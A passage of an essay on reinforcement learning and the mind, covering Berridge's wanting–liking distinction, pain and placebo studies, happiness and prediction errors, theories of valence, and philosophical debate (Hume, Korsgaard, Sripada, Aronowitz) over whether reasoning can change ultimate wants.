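In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar expressions. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) recounts how the researchers used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in some rats' striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they showed the usual signs of enjoying it.

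Berridge calls the pull towards a reward *wanting* and the pleasure of getting it *liking*. In people, too, wanting can decrease while liking stays the same. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people want rewards but not how much they enjoy them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them.

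Liking seems to depend on a much smaller system. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat's brain. Injecting a hotspot with opioids or certain other chemicals can double or triple a rat's signs of pleasure at a sweet taste, but dopamine never does. The same injection just outside a hotspot often makes the rat want food more without liking it more.

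Studies of licking give a different result. Rats normally lick a sweet solution in long bursts, and in shorter bursts if it is diluted. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that drugs that block some dopamine receptors also shorten the bursts, as if the solution had become less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reasonably replies that licking depends on wanting as well as liking, because a rat has to approach a spout and choose to keep drinking, whereas it makes facial expressions even when the solution is put into its mouth.

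### Can pleasure still be the reward?

The results from rats without dopamine refute the idea that dopamine is pleasure, but they don't immediately refute the idea that pleasure is the reward signal. If dopamine carries the prediction error, destroying it could remove the error signal and leave the reward, r, intact. The rat would still enjoy the sugar but could no longer learn from that pleasure.

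That explanation doesn't account for why the rats stopped eating. They had presumably eaten all their lives and had high cached values for food. Losing a teaching signal should stop those values from changing, but the rats should still act on them. Dopamine must therefore help turn values into action as well as carry prediction errors. The rats could also still learn to dislike a sweet taste, and gaped at it in disgust after being trained to avoid it, so this kind of learning needs little or no dopamine.

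A bigger problem for equating reward with pleasure is that people sometimes learn without pleasure. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users felt nothing from either and said both were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine they took to be a placebo, but not for an actual placebo. The drugs strengthened these people's behaviour without giving them any pleasure they could report.

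Wanting can also grow while liking stays the same or falls. Robinson and Berridge think this happens in addiction because repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to the drug and to reminders of it, sometimes for years. This would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, even when they don't expect to enjoy the drug much.

The same distinction suggests that the current from their electrodes may have given Olds's rats a strong urge but little pleasure. Berridge points out that such electrodes often made rats start eating, drinking or mating as soon as the current came on. When doctors in Germany first switched on an electrode in a man's nucleus accumbens, he said that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he went the next day.

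At a 2023 conference, Sutton and Haas discussed how reward relates to feeling but disagreed about the exact relation. According to Taha's report of the session, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, pleasure and pain are biological signals of reward and value but aren't the same as reward, and they sometimes diverge from it. An athlete, for example, puts up with pain in training for the reward of reaching her goals.

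The distinction is sound, but the athlete is a poor example of it. Her pain could be a negative reward that she accepts because she expects a larger positive one later. If a week's training gives her a reward of −3 and leads to a win worth 10, the total is 7, and pain and reward have not diverged. The cocaine users are a better example, because their behaviour changed as if they had received a reward that they couldn't feel.

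### Pain as a teaching signal

Seymour argues in *Pain* (2019) that pain exists mainly to control behaviour. A child who pulls a hand off a hot stove limits one burn, but benefits more from avoiding hot stoves afterwards. Seymour therefore distinguishes pain from nociception, the detection of harmful heat, pressure or chemicals by the nerves. The brain uses information from nociception to construct pain, which acts as the negative reward in learning.

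Suppose the child takes five actions in a row and ends up in pain. To avoid the pain next time, the child has to know which action was the mistake. The temporal-difference rule solves this credit assignment problem by passing the prediction of pain back to earlier events, as it passed the tone's value back to the light. Brain imaging provides good evidence that people learn about pain this way. They also seem to keep separate estimates of how much pain and how much relief an action will bring, which makes learning safer because a chance of relief can't hide a chance of serious harm.

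Seymour describes several systems that learn from harm, and they may not all use the same signal. Reflexes act within a few hundred milliseconds, using crude input from the spinal cord and brainstem. Slower systems learn cues and habits. Conscious pain is most clearly connected to planning, because a person who remembers how much something hurt will avoid it if she can. Conscious pain is therefore one of the signals people learn from, but much of what they learn from injury may depend on signals they don't feel.

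Pain can lose its unpleasantness through learning. In an early conditioning experiment that Seymour cites, a painful stimulus regularly came before food. After training, the animals no longer tried to defend themselves from it and responded only as if food were coming. They had also lost their defensive reflexes, which suggests that the brain had reduced the pain signal itself at an early stage. Under the temporal-difference rule, one would instead expect the pain to keep its reward of, say, −2 while the food it predicts adds 5, for a total of 3.

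### How expectation changes pain

Expectation alone can also change how much something hurts. Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, describes an experiment published in 2011 in which Ulrike Bingel and colleagues applied painful heat to volunteers while giving them remifentanil, a strong opioid painkiller. The heat and the drug concentration stayed the same, but expecting relief doubled the benefit of the drug, and expecting the opposite abolished it.

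Other findings make it unlikely that people are simply reporting what they think the experimenter wants to hear. Berg cites brain scans showing that a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, causes the brain to release its own opioids. Expecting more pain increases activity as far down as the spinal cord.

One explanation is that the brain treats pain as an estimate of harm and combines what the nerves detect with what it already expects. Suppose the nerves indicate a pain of 8 out of 10 and a person expects 4. If the brain treats both as equally reliable, the person should feel a pain of 6. If it treats the expectation as three times as reliable, the person should feel 5. Seymour reports that the effect of expectation grows with people's certainty, as this explanation predicts.

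But pain also varies with how useful it is. Seymour argues that a brief pain should be stronger when a person is uncertain about its cause, can do something about it and will have chances to use what she learns. Lasting pain should instead be weaker while she is learning how to relieve it, because strong pain would distract her. In experiments, lasting pain did feel weaker when people could control their relief but were unsure how to get it. If pain were an accurate estimate of harm, it wouldn't change in this way, because the injury is the same.

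In these findings, a belief about a painkiller changes the pain itself, a primary negative reward, whereas the smoker who gave up after reading about cancer had a new belief that changed only her predictions. Nativists can reply that an inherited rule sets pain according to the brain's estimate of harm, and that expectations are one input to the estimate. This is plausible for pain, where the input is a fairly simple forecast. But it means that what a doctor tells a patient can alter a reward, which is hard to fit with a reward signal that depends only on the state of the body.

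### Pain that people don't mind

Pain has an unpleasant part and a sensory part, which includes its location and whether it burns or stabs. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia recognise a pinprick as painful but don't mind it. They may not pull away, and some laugh. The condition can follow damage to the insula, a region folded inside the cortex. Philosophers disagree about whether a sensation that doesn't bother the person feeling it should count as pain.

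Opioids and cingulotomy, an operation on the cingulate cortex that surgeons have used for severe pain, have a similar but milder effect. Seymour notes that patients can still tell painful stimuli apart after the treatment relieves their pain. He suggests that the brain needs this separation because an animal escaping from a predator has to suppress the distress of a wound while keeping track of where the wound is.

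If pain trains behaviour, it does so through its unpleasantness, because a sensation that a person doesn't mind gives her no reason to avoid its cause. The very few known cases of asymbolia, in which people feel pain but don't mind it, come from brain damage, so they don't show that people can stop minding pain by thinking about it.

### Happiness and prediction errors

Happiness lasts longer than a taste or a burn. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) had volunteers choose between safe amounts of money and gambles, and every so often asked them how happy they were at that moment. Recent expectations and prediction errors explained the answers, but total earnings didn't. Activity in the striatum during the task also predicted changes in happiness, according to Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness*. The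 researchers replicated the behavioural result with 18,420 people who played a smartphone game.

*Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives the equation, which in a more compact form is

happiness after round t = w₀ + Σ γ^(t−j) × (w₁CRⱼ + w₂EVⱼ + w₃RPEⱼ)

Here w₀ is the person's baseline mood. For each earlier round j, CR is the safe reward if she chose it, EV is the average return of the gamble if she chose that, and RPE is the gamble's result minus its average return. The other weights set how much each of these matters. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives recent rounds more influence.

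Suppose expected value has a weight of 1 and prediction error a weight of 2. If a woman wins £10 on a gamble with an even chance of £10 or nothing, the expected value was 5 and the error is 5, so her happiness rises by 5 + 2 × 5 = 15. If she had only a one-in-ten chance of winning the same £10, it rises by 1 + 2 × 9 = 19. Low expectations make a win more pleasing only because the error has a larger weight than the expected value. With equal weights, the expectation would cancel out and only the £10 would matter. If the forgetting factor is 0.5, half of the effect remains one round later.

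A preregistered study in 2021 mostly confirmed the result, according to FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in a database of replications. But the equation accounted for only about a third of the variation in happiness ratings in *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, a study of 74 people with and without depression. Prediction errors affected depressed people's happiness as much as anyone else's, but people with worse symptoms had lower baseline happiness.

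Happiness in this task could be something like a total of recent prediction errors, with older ones counting for less. Safe rewards and expected values raise happiness too, but this could fit the account because an offer can itself be better than expected. A participant may be pleased to see a good gamble before learning the outcome, just as dopamine neurons fire at a light that predicts juice.

*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) separated the size of a reward from its probability. People had to learn how likely each option was to pay, and the amount it paid was unrelated to that likelihood. Their happiness rose when an option paid off more often than they had thought, which was useful to know for later choices. Getting a larger amount than expected influenced their behaviour but not their happiness. If happiness were the reward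 signal, more money should have made them happier, so happiness seems closer to a sign that learning is going well.

Dopamine alone probably can't explain even this kind of happiness. In *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, Kishida and Sands describe recordings of dopamine in people playing an investment game. When players had bet most of their money, a better return than expected raised their dopamine, as usual. When they had bet little, it rose less or even fell, apparently because the better return also meant they had missed a chance to earn more.

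### Pleasure as an early estimate

If pleasure isn't needed for wanting or for every kind of learning, it needs another explanation. Dayan (2022) proposes one in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*. Like Keramati and Gutkin, Dayan treats a pleasant taste as a guess at what food will do for the body. In Dayan's account the guess is provisional, and it is useful because the food's worth becomes clear only after digestion, when the animal has already done many other things.

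Dayan builds this guess into the prediction error by borrowing a method from computer science called potential-based shaping:

error = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

The potential, φ, is a hint about how good a state is. It rises when the animal tastes something sweet and falls back once the gut has assessed the food. The two changes cancel out over the meal, so the hint speeds up learning without altering what the animal ends up learning. Dayan compares liking to a loan that the later signal from the gut has to repay.

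To illustrate this, Dayan simulated three flavours. One was nutritious but not sweet, another was very sweet but had no nutrients, and a third was moderately sweet and nutritious. In a simplified version with one step between taste and digestion and a learning rate of 0.4, the value of going to get each food changes as follows:

| Food | Sweetness | Nutrition | Value after 1 meal | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
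|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutritious, not sweet | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.33 | 1.91 |
| Sweet, not nutritious | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The sweet food with no nutrients is attractive at first but then loses nearly all its value, although it still tastes just as sweet. To Dayan's knowledge, nobody had run this experiment on animals. But other experiments, in which animals tasted one thing while a tube delivered another to their stomachs, suggest that long-term consumption depends more on nutrients than on taste.

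The model does not easily explain why people who have drunk diet cola for years still want it. They may want it for the caffeine, or they may fail to connect what they taste with what their gut later detects. Dayan notes that animals easily confuse nutritious and non-nutritious pellets eaten less than two minutes apart. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the model harder to test outside a laboratory.

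Liking can change, as Dickinson found when watermelon made him gag. But when an animal discovers that a food is nourishing, its wanting for the food seems to change far more than its liking, which would limit what incentive learning can achieve through liking alone.

Dayan also suggests that there may be no separate reward. Evolution might have given animals a potential that estimates something like how long they are likely to live, given the state of their bodies, and increases in this potential would then serve as reward. If the potential is the negative of Keramati and Gutkin's drive, the term φ(s′) − φ(s) becomes D(H) − D(H + K), which is their definition of reward. Pleasure and relief would then be similar quantities, with pleasure based on taste and smell and relief based on signals from inside the body.

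Pleasures such as music are harder to explain as loans, because nothing like digestion follows them. Dayan and Aenne Brielmann propose that people like sights and sounds that make their senses better at processing what they are likely to meet later. A lasting improvement wouldn't need to be repaid, but it is less clear how it would make anyone want to hear a song again, as Dayan more or less admits.

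### "This is good" or "more of this"

Philosophers call the goodness or badness of an experience its *valence*, and disagree about what it conveys. Carruthers compares two theories in *On Valence*. According to evaluativism, which Carruthers defends, a pleasant experience represents something as good. According to imperativism, a pleasant experience is the instruction "more of this!" and pain is the instruction "less of this!".

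In the version of imperativism that Carruthers considers, valence is a command such as "more of this", where "this" refers to the experience itself. If valence also drives all decisions, then all people ultimately want is to have some experiences and avoid others, which is a form of hedonism. But if valence represents things in the world as good, a parent who is pleased by her child's recovery can want the recovery rather than the pleasure.

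Valence has two main roles in Carruthers's account. When someone plans, she imagines each option, reacts to it with some pleasure or displeasure, and usually picks the one with the best overall reaction. When she then experiences the result, her brain compares the pleasure with the expected pleasure and corrects the stored value. In this account, valence corresponds to the reward r, and the prediction error is a separate signal that arises when valence differs from expectation.

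One of Carruthers's arguments against imperativism is that people stare at gruesome accidents. If their horror meant "less of this!", they should look away, whereas it makes sense to pay attention to something bad. An imperativist could answer that curiosity produces a competing command. Carruthers's example in *Pleasure and Desire* is harder to answer, although it targets a different theory. People enjoy finishing a tedious job, but they rarely want to prolong the finishing or start another such job.

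In the same essay, Carruthers explains desire in terms of pleasure. On this account, wanting a slice of cake means imagining it with some pleasure built into the thought. Berridge's rats are awkward for this account because they still liked sugar but didn't seek it. Carruthers could reply that the rats had lost the pleasure of anticipating sugar but kept the pleasure of tasting it. People with addictions who want a drug they don't expect to enjoy are a harder case.

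Butlin, in the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, tries to identify valence without choosing between the two theories. Butlin proposes that a valenced experience has to

- pick out something present or imagined, such as an action, a state or a stimulus;
- motivate behaviour that treats it as good or bad, perhaps by causing learning;
- feed into further thinking and not cause the action directly, a condition Butlin marks as uncertain;
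- be conscious.

The pain of touching a bruise counts as valence because it makes a person stop touching the bruise. Turning left at a junction out of habit doesn't count, because the habit doesn't involve evaluating the junction as good or bad. Feeling motivated to do something doesn't count either, which fits Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. Pain asymbolia also fits this account, since patients have a conscious sensation that doesn't motivate them to escape it.

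Under Butlin's conditions, a reward signal can occur without valence if it trains behaviour unconsciously. Valence can also occur without a reward signal, if imagining something pleasant affects a choice but produces no learning. The conditions help sort cases, including disputed ones in artificial systems, but they don't explain why anything feels good or bad.

### Pain that comes as no surprise

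Berg makes a much stronger claim, that valence is the same thing as "goal-relative prediction error". A learner has to know whether a result was better or worse, not only how far it was from the target. Berg argues that this plus or minus sign has the same structure and function as the feeling of good or bad, so the two are probably one thing, just as heat turned out to be the motion of molecules.

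A dental patient who knows exactly how much the needle will hurt is a simple test. Suppose a pain of −2 is coming, and compare what she expects with what she gets:

| Pain | Expected | Received | Prediction error | Difference from a goal of no pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fully expected | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Milder than expected | −2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

If valence were ordinary prediction error, a fully expected needle wouldn't hurt, and one milder than expected would be pleasant. Berg accepts that an expected penalty still feels bad, and says this is because it thwarts an active goal. But then the feeling follows the last column of the table, which measures distance from a goal and doesn't depend on what the patient expected. That distance is much like reward in the homeostatic view, and calling it a prediction error is misleading. Ordinary prediction error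 may still contribute something, such as relief when the needle hurts less than the patient feared.

Placebo effects fit the theory badly, although Berg treats them as perhaps the cleanest evidence for it. Someone who expects little pain and gets the usual amount has a worse prediction error than someone who expected a lot, so according to the theory she should feel worse. In Bingel's experiment, people who expected relief felt better. This is the result we would expect if the brain averages expectation with the signal from the nerves. Berg suggests that placebos change the goal against which the brain judges pain, but there is no obvious reason why hearing that a drug works should make anyone's goals easier to satisfy.

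In response to the work on wanting and liking, Berg says the brain makes two kinds of evaluation, each with its own kind of feeling. Berg leaves open whether the pleasure of a taste involves comparison with a goal. If it doesn't, the theory doesn't cover one of the most familiar kinds of pleasure.

Unconscious learning is another problem for the claim that learning requires feeling. Pober argues in *Non-Experiential Evaluation* that the brain's reward system can work without any felt pleasure. In one study Pober cites, people saw the amount of money at stake too briefly to be aware of it, and larger amounts still produced more activity in brain areas involved in motivation. Pober adds that a feeling lasts only while it is felt, so it can't store what an animal has learned about yesterday's food. Berg could say that these people had feelings they couldn't report, as the cocaine users may have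 had, but then it would be hard to find any observation that could count against the theory.

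## Can reasoning change what a person ultimately wants?

Philosophers who use reinforcement learning to explain the mind usually assume that a person's reward function encodes her ultimate wants, and that her predictions and model of the world encode her beliefs. On this assumption, reasoning can change what she does by improving her beliefs, but it can change her ultimate wants only if it can change her reward function. The idea that wants and beliefs are separate is much older than reinforcement learning.

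### Hume and a rationalist reply

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in 1739 that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions", by which he meant desires, aversions and emotions. Hume thought that reason discovers truths, either about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or about causes and effects. Such truths motivate only people who already care about the outcome. Someone who learns that a road leads to Edinburgh has no motive to take it unless she wants something there. Hume also thought that a passion doesn't represent the world, so it can't be false in the way a belief can.

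Reason can still correct a desire that depends on a mistake. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what is in a bottle because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Once he learns this, he no longer wants to drink from the bottle, but he still wants gin. In *Reason and Desire*, Michael Smith observes that cases of the kind Hume described depend on failures of theoretical reason, or reasoning about what is true.

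Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, distinguishes two doubts about whether reason can do more than serve existing desires. The first is whether reason alone provides any principles that tell people what to do. Immanuel Kant thought it did, and proposed that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Critics doubt that this test rules anything out. The second is whether such a principle could move anyone who had no prior desire to follow it.

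Korsgaard argues that doubt about whether reason can motivate people depends on doubt about whether reason can supply principles for action. A reason must be able to move people insofar as they are rational, but people aren't always rational. A depressed person may see how to get what she wants and still do nothing, and nobody concludes that she had no reason to act. Likewise, a person's indifference to a moral principle doesn't show that the principle gives her no reason. If reason supplies such principles, a fully rational person could act on them.

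Hubin (1999) replies in *What's special about humeanism* that Hume's followers can still connect reasons with motivation in a way their rivals can't. Korsgaard's argument is good, but it only covers what a rational person could do. Whether human brains can turn an accepted principle into a motive is partly an empirical question, and theories based on reinforcement learning are attempts to answer it.

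### Desire as a state of the reward system

According to a common theory, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, although he gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. He is disposed to turn radios on but doesn't seem to want them on. Timothy Schroeder, later joined by Nomy Arpaly, therefore proposed that people want something for its own sake when their brains treat it as a reward, meaning that perceiving it or thinking about it helps produce the signal that drives reward learning.

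*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) explains the theory with Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If the smile sets off a positive learning signal, he wanted her to smile, probably because he wanted her approval. He can have this desire while asleep, because the desire is the way his reward system is organised. Schroeder compares a desire to a light bulb wired to a switch, where the thought of the desired thing flips the switch.

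The theory allows for wants that have nothing to do with the body, such as wanting one's father to be happy. It doesn't settle how the brain came to treat a father's happiness as a reward, so nativists and defenders of the goal-based view could both accept it.

Pober thinks Schroeder and Arpaly identify desire with the wrong part of the reward system. An example is Marge, who has never tasted frog legs and is sure she will hate them, but eats some at a dinner party to be polite and loves them. Schroeder and Arpaly's theory seems to imply that Marge wanted frog legs all along, because her brain was always ready to treat the taste as a reward. Pober instead identifies desire with the reward system's expectation of reward, so on this view Marge began to want frog legs only after she had tasted them.

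Whether people with addictions are responsible for taking drugs depends partly on whether desires are expectations of reward. Their reward systems predict more reward from the drug than it delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a faulty prediction and not a desire, so they think it can reduce a person's responsibility. If desires are expectations of reward, as Pober argues, then the faulty prediction is itself a desire and doesn't excuse the person in this way.

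Haas defines desire more broadly, as attributing either reward or expected value to something. This covers wanting to grind coffee beans as a step towards coffee. If wants include expectations, reasoning can change them, as it did for the smoker who read about lung cancer, but nativists already accept that kind of change.

### Evaluation in perception and memory

Hume's division also suggests that beliefs form independently of wants. Haas (2023) argues in *The Evaluative Mind* that the brain uses reward and value to select what people perceive, notice and remember, as well as what they do. When experimenters show a face to one eye and a house to the other, people see the images alternate. If the experimenters link one image with a reward, people tend to see it first or for longer. If they link it with a punishment, people see more of the other image.

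People are also more likely to remember to do something later if money depends on it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the reward system, often struggle with this kind of memory, but this is weaker evidence because the disease also affects many other abilities.

Haas concludes that the mind constantly evaluates as well as thinks, but doesn't claim that all perception, thought and movement depend on evaluation. An evolved mind is untidy, and some of its abilities may have little to do with value.

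If Haas is right, a person's wants help select the facts she reasons from. Someone who loves her job may notice and remember its good days, then logically conclude that she should stay. Reasoning would then be less independent than it seems, but a rationalist needs to show that reasoning can change wants, and this shows only the reverse.

### Sripada's argument that learning can't revise its own aim

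The philosopher and psychiatrist Sripada set out a theory of human agency in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025). According to *Beyond Deliberation*, a 2026 conference paper, the theory holds that people act on estimates of value that they consult at each decision, and that their earlier intentions explain little of what they do.

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) adds that a reward function gives a person intrinsic aims, such as food and safety, and a weight for each. This lets her compare very different things on one scale. Suppose that by taking a short cut home she gains 2 units of food but loses 1 unit of safety. If both aims have a weight of 1, the short cut is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and she takes it. If safety has a weight of 3 instead, the short cut is worth 2 − 3 = −1 and she goes the long way round.

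The same brain regions respond to food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and their activity predicts how people trade these off. This is part of the evidence for a common scale, but it is less decisive than it looks, because Frömer and colleagues found that activity in some of these regions tracks how well an option fits a person's goal.

Critics also point out that some learning methods don't store values. Someone who has learned to play rock, paper, scissors well chooses each move a third of the time, and those fractions don't represent the value of any move. Sripada replies that reward still determined which tendencies grew stronger during learning. The reply is convincing, and it matters for the argument about responsibility because it means reward sets the standard of success whichever method the agent uses.

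In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a 2026 talk, Sripada argues that an agent of this kind can't be truly responsible for what it does:

1. The agent's reward function comes from outside it, from a designer or from biology. It determines what the agent seeks for its own sake.
2. Suppose the function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent may get grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if it knows what its actions are worth and makes no mistakes, it will always choose cheese.
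3. Learning can't reverse these numbers. To learn is to do better by some standard, and the reward function is the standard.
4. Now replace cheese with something bad and grapes with something good. The agent can't knowingly and competently do the good thing, and it can't learn to want to. It therefore doesn't deserve blame for doing the bad thing.

If people are reinforcement learning agents, the conclusion applies to them too. Sripada considers it an open empirical question whether they are.

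Sripada's argument against moral responsibility avoids two assumptions that older arguments rely on and many philosophers reject. Peter van Inwagen's argument assumes that the distant past and the laws of nature determine everything people do. Galen Strawson's assumes that people can be responsible for their actions only if they are responsible for the desires behind those actions.

The third step matters most for whether reasoning can change ultimate wants. Suppose the agent is offered a pill that would make it prefer grapes. If it plans by its present rewards, it values a future with ten grapes at 0 and one with ten pieces of cheese at 100, so it refuses the pill. Injury or puberty, for example, could still change its reward function, but Sripada claims that such a change wouldn't be a rational response to anything the agent had learned.

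### How a football team becomes a reward

Sripada thinks a person's desire for the Detroit Lions, an American football team, to win develops from inherited tendencies to become attached to certain kinds of thing. A boy might inherit a liking for the company of his father and friends, and for displays of athletic skill. He watches the Lions with them, and eventually the team itself becomes a source of reward. Its wins and losses then produce reward signals that he can learn from. When Sripada calls a reward function "prespecified", this is shorthand for the inherited tendencies.

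Attachment seems to go beyond secondary reward. The tone lost its value for the mouse when the cheese stopped coming, but a fan may care about the Lions long after his father has died and his friends have moved away. If so, experience has given him a new reward. Sripada suggests only a rough account of how this happens, in which the brain infers a hidden cause behind several things it observes.

This makes the argument about responsibility weaker for people than for the agent with the cheese. An inherited liking for loyalty and courage could attach one person to a criminal gang and another to a fire brigade. Such a general tendency is neither good nor bad, and it doesn't prevent anyone from knowingly doing good. Sripada could answer that nobody chooses the family and town where she forms her first attachments. That is true, but the argument would then depend on the claim that people aren't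 responsible for how they came to want things. It would be much closer to Strawson's argument, which Sripada hoped to do without.

### Higher aims and moral principles

Sripada considers several ways to give the agent more control over its aims. Putting it in a larger and more complicated world doesn't help, because it still ranks its options by the same rewards. Randomizing some of its choices only makes it harder to predict.

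An agent might choose its own reward function. But it would need a standard for choosing, such as long-term health, and this higher-order reward would be as fixed as the original one. Defenders of the goal-based view face the same regress when they explain goals by higher goals. Singh and colleagues could search for better reward functions only because they had already defined fitness.

A more promising idea is to give the agent an aim with no specific content, such as "do whatever morality requires". Suppose the agent starts with the principle that it should deceive people whenever doing so benefits it. It asks whether it could rationally will everyone to follow this principle, finds that it couldn't, and adopts a principle against deception. Reasoning has changed how the agent treats people without changing its reward function.

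Sripada replies that another agent might have the aim "do whatever your selfish interests require". This agent could follow the same reasoning about deception to the same conclusion, but the conclusion wouldn't motivate it. The first agent was simply lucky to have the aim it did.

This is a good reply about responsibility, but anyone who gives it concedes a lot to rationalists about the power of reasoning. If people had inherited an aim as general as doing what morality requires, reasoning could determine whether they ate meat, kept a promise or fought in a war. Their ultimate want would never have changed, but we would learn very little about them from knowing that.

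Korsgaard could also object to the word "competently". Sripada counts the selfish agent as competent because it makes no mistakes in pursuing its reward. But if there are valid principles of reason, an agent that recognises one and isn't moved by it is irrational, no matter how efficiently it pursues its reward. Measuring competence by reward therefore assumes that Hume is right. Sripada's argument still works without the word, though, because if the agent can't act on the principle, calling it irrational doesn't make it any fairer to blame it.

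### Can experience correct a bad starting point?

People who follow Bayes's rule can move away from their starting beliefs as they see more evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time. One person begins 90% sure that it is the 80% coin, and another only 10% sure. After five heads in a row, the first is 99.99% sure and the second 99.1%. Only someone who started at exactly 0% or 100% could never change her mind. An agent with bad aims might likewise learn better ones from enough experience.

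Sripada argues that this comparison matches the wrong parts. Beliefs correspond to an agent's estimates of value, which experience does change. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy we use to judge beliefs. One such standard is the Brier score, the squared difference between a person's confidence and the truth, where lower is better. If the coin is the 80% one, a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 and a confidence of 0.1 scores 0.81. A learner that wanted the highest score would use every toss to become more wrong, and no number of tosses would teach it to prefer accuracy.

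Sripada is right about standard reinforcement learning, but evidentialism treats reward signals as evidence of value rather than as what determines it. On this account, an agent's view of what is worth having for its own sake is a kind of belief. An agent that at first rated cheese above grapes could discover that it was wrong and then knowingly and competently choose grapes. Carruthers also holds that desires represent value and can be correct or incorrect, which contradicts Hume's claim that passions represent nothing.

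But evidentialism only partly escapes Sripada's argument. On de Font-Reaulx's account, reasoning can change much of what people want for its own sake, but it can't change their ultimate aim, which is always basic value. This limit matters because de Font-Reaulx's definition allows some people's basic value to depend only on their own advantage. Such a person could change her mind about money, fame and friendship and still be entirely selfish. The limit would hardly matter if basic value were the same for everyone and included the good of others, because people would then behave better the more they learned.

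### "Meat or dairy?"

Schroeder, Haas and Sripada look for a person's values in her rewards or in her estimates of future reward. Aronowitz argues that this approach leaves out some values. In Aronowitz's example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household that kept meat and dairy apart, and later became an atheist. She now both thinks and feels that the rule is pointless. Yet when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still thinks of a day as starting at sunset. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might well eat something different.

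Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent. Her old values remain in her state space, the set of categories she uses to sort situations and options before deciding what they are worth.

A person's categories can affect her choices as much as her rewards do. Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always picks whatever option is best for birds. When he buys windows, he considers only whether to get single or double panes. He knows that a visible coating protects birds much better than a transparent one, but he doesn't think about coatings while he is choosing. Suppose the windows do the following amounts of harm to birds, and the shop is equally likely to send either coating:

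| | Single pane | Double pane | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible coating | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Transparent coating | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | |

Hamza orders double panes, with an expected harm of 5. If he had divided the windows by coating, he could have reduced it to 1.5. He estimated both of his options correctly and chose the better one, but he still did badly by his own standard. Sripada's second step therefore holds only if the agent also divides its options in the best way. People rarely do, so reasoning can change what they pursue by giving them better categories, even if their rewards stay the same.

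Someone could object that categories merely reflect values, and that Hamza cares fully about birds but thinks badly. Aronowitz accepts that categories merely reflect values in some agents. Suppose a designer builds one agent to find its way through hedge mazes and another to trim the hedges. For each agent, the best categories are those that best balance the success of its plans against the effort of using the categories. The first agent needs little more than a floor plan, while the second has to represent the height of the hedges. The designer works out the categories from the goal, so they add nothing to what the agent values.

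Human categories also have other sources. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, where French tends to use a new verb and German doesn't. People also store the boundaries between events in long-term memory, which is slow to change. Reorganising all of it every time their values changed would take a lot of effort, so it makes sense for old categories to remain.

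This is good evidence that categories don't simply follow a person's present rewards, but weaker evidence that they are part of her values. A French speaker's sense of when an event begins doesn't obviously express a value, and Masha's categories may be no more than a mental habit. Aronowitz also knew of no study that had tested whether people's past values persist in their present categories.

*Beyond Deliberation* describes a related effect of intentions. Someone who intends to take a particular job stops considering others, so she never works out how much she would value them. Over months, her memory of the plan may become more abstract, until it is a plan for a certain kind of career. A similar job elsewhere, which she had ruled out, is then an option again, and her goal has changed without her reconsidering it.

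Aronowitz thinks that changes in categories can also give people reasons to change what they care about. In one example, Zaid doesn't care about birds, but he spends a lot of time planning with his brother, who does. He gradually picks up his brother's habit of sorting things by how they affect birds. Aronowitz thinks Zaid now has some reason to start caring about birds, because it is better for his values to fit together, but isn't sure that others will find this intuitive.

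Wants are hard to separate cleanly from beliefs in this example. Whether a window is safe for birds is a question of fact, but regularly thinking to ask that question is part of caring about birds. If Zaid comes to care about them, he will have gained a new want partly by learning to see the world differently. But he may never find the safety of birds rewarding, even with the new categories, and he may stop asking about it once he no longer makes plans with his brother.

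## How far the comparison with artificial agents holds

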